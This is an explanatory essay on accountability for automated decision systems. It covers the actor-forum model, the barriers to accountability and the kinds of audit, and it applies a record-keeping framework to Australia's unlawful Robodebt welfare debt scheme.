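# Accountability for algorithmic systems: how duties are divided among those who build, test and oversee them

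## What accountability means and who owes it to whom

Algorithmic accountability concerns who must explain a decision that a person or organisation makes with the help of software, who can demand the explanation, and what may follow if the explanation is poor. Governments use automated systems to assess claims for welfare and housing, lenders use them to set credit limits, and employers use them to sort job applications. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The main ideas in the subject come from political theorists and moral philosophers, who mostly had ministers, civil servants and ordinary computer programs in mind.

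Suppose a bank refuses a woman's loan application within seconds. A vendor sold the bank its scoring software, another firm trained the statistical model inside it, and a manager at the bank chose the score below which applications fail. If the refusal was a mistake, it is not obvious which of them has to answer for it, or whether she can make them. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions two similar real disputes. Regulators investigated Apple Card after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property rights protected it.

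### Actor, forum and consequences

Writers on algorithms tend to take their definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Bovens wanted a test for whether EU bodies were accountable to anyone, and found that people used the word for everything from openness to courteous service. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which can be a person such as a minister or a body such as a court, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

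If the bank is the actor and a financial regulator is the forum, the bank first gives an account of how many applications it refused, where it set the cut-off and why. The regulator then questions the account, and may doubt the figures or the legitimacy of what the bank did. Finally, the regulator reaches a judgment, and may be satisfied, fine the bank or order it to reconsider the refusals. Bovens also counts informal consequences, such as bad publicity or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

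Theorists disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some would settle for reporting and debate. Bovens includes them because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, separates accountability from the non-committal provision of information. He chose the softer word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can still be good at securing redress. The forum can also rely on others to act. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency. People who test algorithms are often in the audit office's position, and their findings then matter only if someone with more power acts on them.

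Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum:

- political: elected representatives, parties, voters and, increasingly, the media
- legal: the courts
- administrative: auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen and supervisory authorities
- professional: peers and disciplinary tribunals
- social: interest groups, clients and other members of the public

He left open whether social forums count as forums, because they often have no means of judging or sanctioning. An actor may face several forums at once, each with its own criteria, which he calls the problem of many eyes. Even if a court found the bank's refusal lawful, a newspaper might still ask whether it was fair.

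Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, applied this model to software. She collected 242 articles from 2008 to 2018 and sorted the 93 most important under the headings of actor, forum, relationship, account and consequences. The actor is still human or corporate, and the account is about the algorithmic system. She distinguishes three roles: decision makers, who commission a system and settle its specifications; developers, who build it; and users, who work with its output.

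The roles are hard to separate on the points a forum would want to ask about. A lending model can err by refusing people who would have repaid or by accepting people who will not, and someone has to decide how to weigh one error against the other. Specifications often omit this decision, as Wieringa reports from earlier work, so developers make an ethical choice that they may not recognise as one. What a user can answer for depends on the system's design. Some systems only recommend an action and wait for a person's consent, others act unless a person stops them, and others run without human oversight. Wieringa therefore wants the account to cover the system's whole life, from planning to maintenance, with different actors answering to different forums for different parts.

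### Transparency, responsibility and liability

Transparency helps a forum but does not create one. The bank could publish its entire scoring model and still owe nobody an answer. Wieringa adds that people can see how a system works without learning why anyone thought it was good enough, or wanted it in the first place.

Moral responsibility is about fault. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum followed Joel Feinberg's view that people deserve blame for harm when their faulty action caused it. She called them accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She later connected this idea to the actor and the forum in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, written with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022). They write that blame for a harm is almost always enough to make someone an accountable actor, but not always necessary. A forum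 may also call on people who did nothing wrong, because they head the organisation, can explain what happened or have the money to pay.

Some computer scientists hold the stricter view that nobody can be accountable for what they did not cause. Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*, show that who is accountable then depends heavily on how the causes are described. They use the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software misdetected her, the safety driver was distracted, and the emergency brake designed by the chassis manufacturer was switched off. The driver is among those accountable only if the causal diagram has an arrow from the driver to the car's path. Poechhacker and Kacianka defend neither version of the diagram and conclude that people need a shared definition of accountability before a diagram can settle who is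 accountable. That seems right, and it means the forum still has to choose which actor to hold accountable, however good the technical record is.

Liability is about compensation. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the liable party, who steps forward to pay, from the accountable party, who steps forward to answer. A company can be liable without being accountable. Under strict liability, it compensates victims even if nobody has shown that it was at fault, so the refused applicant could in principle receive money without an explanation.

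### The parties

Five parties recur in disputes over automated decisions. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) designs and builds a system or model. The deployer uses it to make or support decisions about people. A tester evaluates or audits the system, and may work inside or outside the developer's organization. Oversight bodies are courts, regulators, ombudsmen and other public bodies with authority over the rest. The affected person bears the consequences of the decision.

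| Party | In the loan case | What it typically knows | What it typically controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The vendor and the firm that trained the model | Training data, design choices, its own test results | Design, updates, contract terms, outsiders' access |
| Deployer | The bank | Its customers, its cut-off score, how staff use the result; often little about the model | Whether to use the system, and for what |
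| Tester | An in-house team, a consultancy or a university group | Whatever its access allows | Its methods and findings, seldom the remedy |
| Oversight body | The financial regulator or a court | What complaints, reports and legal demands bring in | Orders and penalties within its legal powers |
| Affected person | The applicant | The refusal and her own finances, rarely how others fared | Whether to complain, appeal or sue |

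The word "developer" often covers several firms. *LAAF*, a review of research on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), separates the company that trains a general model from the one that adapts it and the one that builds an application on top (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Firms further down this chain can have very little control over what they depend on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up that lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning. This disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was a Google Form.

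### Four barriers to accountability

In a 1996 paper, Nissenbaum named four barriers that keep people from answering for harm done with computers. Cooper and colleagues revisited each barrier in 2022 and found that machine learning had made them harder to overcome.

**Many hands.** Companies make software in teams and build on other companies' software and hardware, so a harm may result from the work of more than one person or company. Machine learning adds more steps. One group frames the problem and gathers data, another picks a type of model and trains many versions, and someone else chooses one and monitors it in use. Small firms often start from a general model that a large company has already trained, which many people also helped build. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through these steps as a solvable technical problem.

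Bovens had met the same problem in government and described four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body, its head on behalf of everyone, any member for the whole, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. He thought the proportionate approach the fairest, and blaming any member for the whole defensible only in special cases such as a small cabinet. If the forum treats the organisation as one body, it doesn't have to work out who did what. That works well for a ministry but less well for the loan, where the forum must first choose among three organisations.

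Nissenbaum objected to treating software bugs as natural hazards for which nobody is responsible. In 1996 this excuse was often just a way to avoid blame. It is more plausible now, because a statistical model will always get some cases wrong, and developers rightly distrust one that scores 100%. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its makers can dismiss every missed tumour as an expected error. If accuracy falls in use, they can blame a bug instead of admitting that they were negligent or that the model performs poorly on new patients.

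**Blaming the computer.** Nissenbaum wrote that blaming a computer is like blaming the bullet in a shooting. The 94% figure can be used to shift blame in the same way. Someone can say that the model is performing as promised and that the fault must lie in the mathematics, even though people decided that 94% was good enough. A forum that rejects one excuse may then be offered the other. Cooper and colleagues give the real example of Northpointe, whose risk-assessment tool for criminal justice was accused of bias. The company answered that different mathematical definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, and pointed to one by which its tool showed no bias.

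**Ownership without liability.** In the 1990s, software companies strengthened their property rights while disclaiming responsibility for harm in their licences. Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in vendors who cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and in manufacturers who blame the human user, as happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot. They favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, so that victims no longer bear losses caused by bad luck. This would give developers a reason to take care, but it would do less to make them explain what went wrong, since a company that must pay regardless of fault has little need to discuss it.

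Cooper and colleagues offer one reason for optimism, which is that many computer scientists set about correcting discrimination by algorithms when they could have dismissed it as a bug or a fact of statistics. This is a fair example for research, but a change in what researchers expect of one another does not oblige vendors to answer to anyone.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

A forum that wants to check an actor's account needs evidence, and people use three words loosely for the work of producing it. Evaluation, the broadest, means measuring what a system does, for instance by running the skin-cancer detector on labelled images and counting its mistakes. Verification means checking whether a particular claim or specification holds. If the vendor promised 94%, a tester might check that figure on the hospital's own patients. Some properties of software can also be proved mathematically.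 An audit is a structured check of a system or an organisation against a stated standard, and it ends in findings. It can therefore cover matters that accuracy figures don't measure, such as who approved the system and what records the company kept.

Audits in older industries are demanding. In aerospace, according to Davis and colleagues, auditors are external and independent, follow a traceable process under a standard, and test at the level where the fault would arise, so a requirement on the whole aircraft is tested on the whole aircraft. Work called AI auditing often lacks these features. Davis and colleagues examined 58 documents on audits that cover the system around the model as well as the model itself, and nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one. Covering the wider system matters in the loan case because an audit of the scoring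 model alone would miss the manager's cut-off.

Audits also differ in who does them and who pays:

- In an **internal audit**, also called first-party, the developer's or deployer's own staff do the work. They can usually see the most and have the least independence.
- In a **commissioned audit**, the audited party hires an outside firm. Access depends on the contract, and so does the auditor's fee.
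- In an **uncommissioned audit**, the auditors have no contract with the audited party. Academics and journalists often work this way, usually with black-box access, which lets them send inputs and see outputs but not the model's internals, its training data or company records.

The term "third-party audit" can mislead because people use it in different ways. Some researchers, as in a 2022 survey of AI auditors, reserve it for audits by people who have no contract with the company, and call commissioned audits "second-party". Many laws call commissioned audits "third-party" because the auditor is a separate firm. A company may therefore meet a legal requirement for a third-party audit by using an auditor that it chose, pays and can decline to hire again.

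### Where the definitions agree

Research on accountability has settled on a common core, the relation between actor and forum. Chaturvedi and colleagues searched five databases for work on language-model applications from January 2022 to March 2026 and kept 122 studies out of 4,512 records. They found that this relation was the dominant framing among studies that define accountability explicitly, though they based this on their reading of the literature and did not count definitions.

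The studies agree less about practice. Chaturvedi and colleagues divide accountability into five dimensions: disclosure and justification, human oversight, organisational governance, moral and professional duty, and enforcement and redress. Oversight and disclosure get most of the attention. Enforcement and redress, which covers investigating failures, correcting them and compensating people, gets the least, although it is the part that Bovens thought essential. There is a similar gap in measurement, since all eight public benchmarks and testing resources that the review lists deal with a system's outputs or security, and none measures how an organisation responds to enforcement.

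## Robodebt: an unlawful debt scheme and the bodies meant to check it

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, relying on an automated calculation that the law did not permit. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, designed and ran the scheme, known as Robodebt, and so was both developer and deployer. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted. Holmes called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out her findings chapter by chapter.

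### How averaging created debts

Recipients told Centrelink each fortnight what they had earned, and the law tied each fortnight's benefit to income in that fortnight. The tax office held the total that employers had paid each person over a year. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission explains in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services spread this annual total evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. Where the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and asked them to prove otherwise. If they did not, it demanded the money back.

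For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and spend the other half on benefits, correctly reporting that she earns nothing.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 each | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| What averaging assigned to her | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each | A$26,000 |
| Income she seemed to have hidden while on benefits | None | A$1,000 each | A$13,000 |

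If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned (a rate chosen for illustration), she would face a false debt of A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in all. The average understates her income for the months she worked by as much as it overstates it for the rest, but she drew no benefits while she worked, so there was no underpayment to offset the debt.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone on steady pay, but many people on benefits do not have a steady income. Writing in Austaxpolicy, Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, singled out students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the average was representative. As early as 2014, Human Services' own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging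 differed from the amounts calculated manually.

### Who had to prove the debt

To recover an overpayment, Centrelink had to be satisfied that it had overpaid someone in a particular past fortnight. An annual income total cannot show that. The scheme instead made recipients disprove the debt, which LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, described as having "shifted the onus" onto them. Reviews went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a person might need payslips from a job that had ended six years earlier, even though Human Services had legal powers to obtain pay records itself.

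In a pilot in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed. Under the scheme's rules, failing to respond was enough to create a debt. The department reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, which critics took to mean a 20% error rate. This understated the error rate, because being given a debt did not show that the person owed anything.

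Human Services passed debts to private collectors who worked on commission. Holmes heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and she was confident that there had been other such deaths.

### Legal advice and the two departments

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt derived from "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislation. The department's officials raised the problem with Human Services in January 2015. That February, Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a brief which stated that the law would have to change, but its wording made it hard to see that averaging was the reason. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March left out averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed". Holmes found that Morrison allowed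 Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal position had changed.

The split between the departments made it easier for officials to avoid asking questions about averaging. By early January 2017, Human Services had obtained no legal advice of its own on Robodebt's use of the method. Social Services commonly did not share its legal advice unless another department asked for it. Holmes concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, refrained from enquiring too closely into how the measure would work without averaging.

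Later opportunities went the same way, according to the Attorney-General’s Department summary:

- In January 2017, amid heavy press criticism, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice. Holmes found that the permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, had officials stop work on it.
- That year the consultancy PwC, which Human Services had hired to help with the scheme's operation, all but finished a report on its deficiencies. Holmes inferred that Campbell decided PwC should not deliver it.
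- In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft advice that was highly problematic for the scheme. The department paid the invoice and never had the draft finalised. Campbell had by then moved across to run Social Services.

PwC was in much the same position as a commissioned auditor, and its client could decline to receive the findings. Holmes also listed all three decisions as failures of record-keeping. Work on reviewability (keeping the records a reviewer needs) is meant to prevent such failures.

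### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, opened an inquiry in January 2017 and told the Department of Social Services that the inquiry would cover compliance with the law. At a meeting on 16 January, department officials did not mention the 2014 advice. Two days later they asked a lawyer who had helped write it for a new opinion. She wrongly advised that averaging could justify a debt as a last resort. Holmes found that pressure from a colleague had influenced her.

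On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked in writing for the legal basis of averaging, and Wilson decided to withhold the 2014 advice. But Human Services had separately supplied the brief that Morrison signed, and the Ombudsman's office asked about its reference to legislative change. Social Services then sent both legal opinions on 1 March and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the process to meet the earlier concerns.

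More than a month before it published its report, the Ombudsman's office therefore had two contradictory opinions. It could have compelled answers and documents or sought its own legal advice, and Holmes criticised it for doing neither. Human Services, meanwhile, treated the report as something to negotiate. *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (InDaily, 2022), an account of the hearings, quotes an official's email telling colleagues they had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report".

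The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised the scheme's planning and communication but did not examine its legality. Its appendix included a letter in which the head of Social Services said that the scheme complied with legislation, and both departments kept citing the report to defend the scheme. This was arguably worse than having no inquiry, because it gave ministers a report they could cite in the scheme's defence. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report, then removed it after Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain". Holmes found that this statement was misleading and that Leon had no proper basis for it.

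### Tribunal decisions that nobody could read

Some recipients challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He directed Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records. A department lawyer found no legal error in the decision, and the department did not appeal, but it continued to average other recipients' incomes.

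It could do so quietly because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions in social security cases. Later applicants could not look up Carney's reasoning, and Human Services did not tell other tribunal members about it. In 2018 Social Services dropped an appeal against another adverse decision, after a lawyer had noted internally that an appeal would make the question of illegality public.

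Carney's case fully met Bovens's definition of accountability, because a forum questioned the department, judged it and imposed a consequence. But the consequence applied only to one person's debt, and Holmes concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this scale.

### The Federal Court

Holmes found that the government tried to avoid a court ruling. Such a ruling would have been public and much harder to ignore. In February 2019 a recipient, Masterton, asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and Human Services recalculated it five days later. By the end of March, government lawyers had advised in draft that she had good prospects of winning. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law, and in October counsel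 advised that there was no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

On 19 November the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. It conceded Amato's case the same month, five years after lawyers at Social Services first warned about averaging. Holmes observed that litigation had been needed to expose what the Ombudsman's office had not.

### Repayments and settlements

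The Prime Minister of Australia put the number of Robodebt victims at more than 500,000 in a 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Kyabram Free Press gives a narrower count of almost 400,000 people, from whom the scheme recovered more than A$750 million between 2016 and 2019.

The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. Holmes estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Later settlements raised the cost, which The New Daily (2026) puts at more than A$2.4 billion.

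Recipients began a class action on the day the government abandoned averaging. The government settled it in November 2020, agreeing to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. After the Royal Commission reported, the claimants appealed against that settlement and added new claims. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money. The Department of Social Services expected payments to start before the end of 2026, according to *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

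The original class action accused the Commonwealth of unjust enrichment and negligence (Federal Court of Australia, 2025) but never went to trial. Cooper and colleagues' distinction between paying for harm and answering for it fits this history closely, because claimants got money from the settlements but most of their explanation from the Royal Commission.

### Findings on individuals

Holmes used a sealed chapter to refer six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which first chose not to investigate. SBS reported that the commission's inspector then found that the commission's head had engaged in misconduct, because he had ties with one of the six and did not adequately recuse himself. An investigation under a deputy commissioner began in April 2025.

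The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 during preparation of the Cabinet submission, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Campbell. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions made during the investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was too weak.

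### A simple rule, and the reforms that followed

Robodebt's central step was to divide a year's pay by the number of fortnights, so people could find the fault without analysing a complex model. Holmes remarked that it "did not take a genius" to see that this would go wrong for people without a consistent income, and critics were saying so publicly by the end of 2016.

Automation let Human Services pursue far more people, and Holmes called the removal of human involvement a key factor in the harm. But the department also ran a manual version of the programme from July 2015, and in 2017 it put back a manual step before averaging. Debts based on averaging alone were just as unlawful when staff were involved.

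Two of the Royal Commission's recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. The first is that the government consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations of how each system works, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. The second proposes a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions for technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability. Opening the rules to experts would have added little in Robodebt's case, since outsiders already understood the rule, and the proposed audit criteria do not include whether a decision is lawful. Other recommendations address what went wrong more directly, by attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, publishing significant tribunal decisions and placing officials under a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman.

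In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, in full or in principle. A further, unnumbered recommendation called for repealing the section of the freedom of information law that protects Cabinet documents. By 2026, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government had implemented the changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Its 2023 commitments on automation were more tentative. It agreed to work on legislation for a consistent framework and to consider setting up the monitoring body, according to *Automated decision-making* by the law firm Hall & Wilcox.

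## Reviewable decision-making: keeping the records a reviewer needs

The Robodebt Royal Commission listed "woefully inadequate record keeping" among the weaknesses in the Australian public service that lay behind the scheme, according to the Goulburn Post. Two years before the commission reported, Cobbe and colleagues published a framework for deciding which records an organisation should keep about its automated decisions. They call a decision process reviewable if its records let a reviewer assess both individual decisions and the whole process. They define the process as running from the first proposal for a system to the effects of its decisions and any later investigation. They wrote mainly about machine learning but expected the framework to suit other software, which would include a simple rule like Robodebt's.

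### How English courts review a decision

Cobbe and colleagues took their approach from English administrative law, which governs decisions by ministers, councils and other public bodies. Someone who objects to such a decision can seek judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the public body acted lawfully. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, the court will not substitute the decision it thinks correct, so the body may reach the same result again if it does so lawfully. However, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, notes in *AI and Public Law* that judges can also reject a decision outside the range of reasonable responses, and in some cases a disproportionate one.

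The courts have developed rules about how officials decide. Officials must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. They may take advice but cannot hand the whole decision to someone else, and they must avoid even the appearance of bias. They have no general duty to give reasons, though statutes and fairness often require them to. Cobbe (2019) examined how these rules apply to automated decisions in the public sector in *Administrative law and the machines of government*. The 2021 framework extends the method, but not the legal standards, to private companies.

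Suppose a council uses a model to rank housing applications. To check whether a decision was based on the right factors, a reviewer would look at the factors the designer chose, the training data, the facts staff entered about the applicant, and the output the official relied on. Cobbe and colleagues think the reviewer can do this without understanding how the model computes its answer. Proxies are the hard part, because a model may rely on something like a postcode, which correlates with a relevant factor but has no bearing on housing need itself.

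The timing of officials' written reasons also matters. Sales explains that courts resist reasons officials first offer after a decision is challenged, particularly if no record from the time supports them. He would allow somewhat more room for later explanations of automated decisions, since many systems cannot readily produce reasons at the time of the decision. But he wants judges to examine such explanations carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot say why the system reached its result.

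### Why explaining the model is not enough

Much research tries to make machine-learning models explainable, for instance by listing the factors that lowered a loan applicant's score. Cobbe and colleagues accept that this helps engineers, but they point out that problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose someone gave it or the way staff use it. An explanation of the applicant's score would not show why the bank's manager chose a particular cut-off. Explanations also leave the applicant to understand and challenge the model herself, when she probably had little choice about dealing with it.

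Cobbe and colleagues list six types of opacity, five of them from earlier writers. The sixth, unwitting opacity, is their own and occurs when nobody thinks to record the human side of the process. The loan examples below are illustrative.

| Type of opacity | Cause | Example in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Someone conceals details for commercial reasons | The vendor cites trade secrets |
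| Illiterate | The reader lacks technical knowledge | The applicant receives the source code |
| Intrinsic | Machine learning does not match human reasoning | Engineers cannot put the model's weighing of 300 inputs into words |
| Unwitting | Nobody realises that the wider process matters | The bank keeps no note of why the manager chose the cut-off |
| Strategic | Someone deliberately makes information hard to use | The bank sends the regulator 50,000 unsorted pages |
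| Inadvertent | Someone makes information hard to use by accident | The bank writes to customers in statistical jargon |

Explanations of models mostly address illiterate and intrinsic opacity. Cobbe and colleagues believe that good record-keeping could substantially address the intentional and unwitting kinds. This is convincing for unwitting opacity but less so for intentional opacity, because a vendor can keep excellent records and still refuse to hand them over.

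*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) takes a different view of what reviewers need. It argues that when a frontier AI model makes a decision, its reasons exist, if anywhere, in internal activity that people cannot yet interpret, so accountability requires a new form of record. The disagreement depends partly on the system. A reviewer can check whether each input to a 20-input scoring model is relevant, but when a language model has read an applicant's entire file, the reviewer can establish from the record only what the model received, not which parts affected the answer.

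### Four tests for a useful record

Keeping everything would recreate the problem of the 50,000 pages. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want organisations to choose records that pass four tests:

- **Relevant:** the record suits the actor who owes the account and the forum that will receive it.
- **Accurate:** it is correct, complete and representative.
- **Proportionate:** its level of detail matches the scrutiny that the process is likely to need.
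- **Comprehensible:** the people who receive it can understand it.

Different reviewers need different records. A court assigning liability for a bad loan model needs more technical detail than an applicant deciding whether to complain. An organisation should therefore work out who may have to answer to whom at each step before deciding what to record.

### Four stages and twelve steps

The framework assigns work to managers, developers and users. These are Wieringa's three roles, though she calls the managers decision makers. The roles describe people's jobs, so all three may exist within the same organisation. Cobbe and colleagues mostly assign the roles by stage, and expect some overlap.

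| Stage and step | Main actors | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Commissioning:** problem definition | Managers | Aim, scope and justification; the process the system replaces; minutes and consultants' reports |
| Impact assessment | Managers | Risks found, who assessed them, advice taken, resulting changes, plans to reassess |
| Procurement | Managers | Contracts, specifications, acceptance tests, checks on suppliers, rights to audit them |
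| **Model building:** data collection | Developers, with managers' approval | Where the data came from, whom it covers, which alternatives the team rejected |
| Pre-processing | Developers, with managers' approval | Treatment of missing values, choice of inputs and labels, reasons for using proxies |
| Training | Developers, with managers' approval | How the team divided the data, methods it tried and dropped, settings |
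| Testing | Developers, with managers' approval | Measures of success and reasons for them; results on accuracy, fairness, safety and security |
| **Decision-making:** deployment | Managers, users and developers | Operating manuals, staff training, technical support, logging and security arrangements |
| Use | Managers and users | Inputs, outputs, times, software version, what the user saw, manual entries, unusual events |
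| Consequences | Managers and users | How the person learned of the decision, what followed, quality checks, reviews of past decisions |
| **Investigation:** audit | Managers, with help from developers and users | Why and how the audit took place, findings, repairs or penalties |
| Disclosure | Managers, with help from developers and users | What the organisation released, to whom, when, in what form and on what basis |

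Earlier descriptions of machine learning concentrated on the middle of this table. Datasheets and model cards, the standard documents for datasets and models, cover much of model building. The framework adds commissioning and investigation, where people make choices that no technical document would capture. The procurement records also address a practical problem, because a deployer that buys a system may be unable to answer a forum's questions later unless its contract lets it audit the supplier or demand information.

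Pre-processing is a technical step that involves human choices. A university that wants to predict which applicants will succeed may use school grades as its measure of success because they are easy to obtain, but grades are an imperfect measure, particularly where past discrimination has affected them. If the team records this choice and its reasons, a reviewer can question the choice without rebuilding the model.

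Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of how a system was actually used, since daily practice tends to depart from the manual. A bank's manual might require an employee to reconsider every narrow refusal, but a regulator would need the log to learn that employees in fact confirmed each one within four seconds.

### The steps applied to Robodebt

Applying the framework to a known failure makes its value clearer. For seven of the twelve steps, the table lists a record that would have exposed the flaw in averaging, the forum that needed it, and what happened instead.

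| Step | Record that would have exposed the flaw | Forum that needed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | A plain description of averaging, with the 2014 legal advice attached | Cabinet | The proposal left averaging out |
| Testing | The 2014 comparison in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual ones | Cabinet and the Ombudsman | The scheme went ahead |
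| Deployment | The pilot's 60% non-response rate, beside the rule that silence could create a debt | Ministers and the Ombudsman | The scheme went ahead |
| Use | For each debt, the person's pay in each fortnight and its source | The recipient and the tribunal | Human Services used an annual total and left recipients to disprove the debt |
| Consequences | Carney's 2017 ruling and a count of similar ones | Other recipients and tribunal members | The tribunal did not publish the ruling, and Human Services did not pass it on |
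| Audit | PwC's report on the scheme's deficiencies | The Ombudsman and parliament | PwC never delivered it |
| Disclosure | A list of the legal advice that Social Services held, released and withheld | The Ombudsman | Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false assurance |

Much of this information already existed. Officials had the legal advice, the comparison of debts and the tribunal's ruling, but withheld them from people who could have acted on them. Keeping more records at those steps would have made the concealment easier to trace, but would not necessarily have prevented it.

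The record of use could have stopped the flawed process. If Human Services had required staff to enter actual pay for each fortnight before raising a debt, staff who had only an annual total could not have completed the form accurately. But they could still have entered the average 26 times, producing a false record that looked complete.

### Too much information, and too much about people

Logging everything is expensive as well as confusing. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) cites mobile apps that generate gigabytes of audit data within minutes. The 2021 framework uses the four tests to select what to record, together with tools that turn raw logs into something the forum can read. But someone has to choose the records before anyone knows what will go wrong, and that person usually works for the organisation under review.

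Detailed records can also expose the people they describe. A log of welfare decisions contains facts about poverty, illness and family life, and it may interest the police or intelligence agencies. Cobbe and colleagues say that organisations should record only what is relevant and proportionate, encrypt the records, restrict access to them and log who views them. These precautions do not remove the conflict between privacy and review. In a case about South Wales Police's use of face recognition, the system protected privacy by deleting images of people it did not recognise, which made it harder to assess whether it treated groups fairly.

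Record-keeping can also expose employees to monitoring. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems, and 47% said that their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. One mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". While 74% said that their organisations kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, only 31% cited legal and regulatory compliance. Organisations have thus built many of their logs for their own purposes, and these logs may lack the information an outside forum needs.

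### Records for show

The same survey is some of the best evidence on how people respond to record-keeping. 87% of respondents said their organisations automatically recorded information about their systems. Of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive. But 23 of the 100 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit.

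That is a single account, and Chappidi and colleagues recruited their respondents online and relied on what they reported about their own workplaces, so the survey doesn't establish how often people falsify records. It does suggest that the "accurate" test is harder to meet than it sounds, because the people who enter the data may have reasons to make it look good.

Automatic checks offer little protection against this. The 2021 framework left open what format a record of a single decision should have. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that the record should answer, including which rule applied, who had authority, what the decision does not establish and how someone can challenge it. Brandes then damaged three invented records in 164 ways and ran them through a schema, a template that software uses to check a file's structure. The schema caught every record with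 a required field missing and none of the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all blank. Even with Brandes's three further checks, a false record would pass.

Real records can be nearly as empty. Online platforms in the EU must file statements of reasons when they restrict users' posts or accounts. Brandes examined 25 statements, one from each of 25 platforms, using a language model to code the text and checking its work himself. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. The sample is small, but the explanations were missing even though the law prescribes what the statements must contain.

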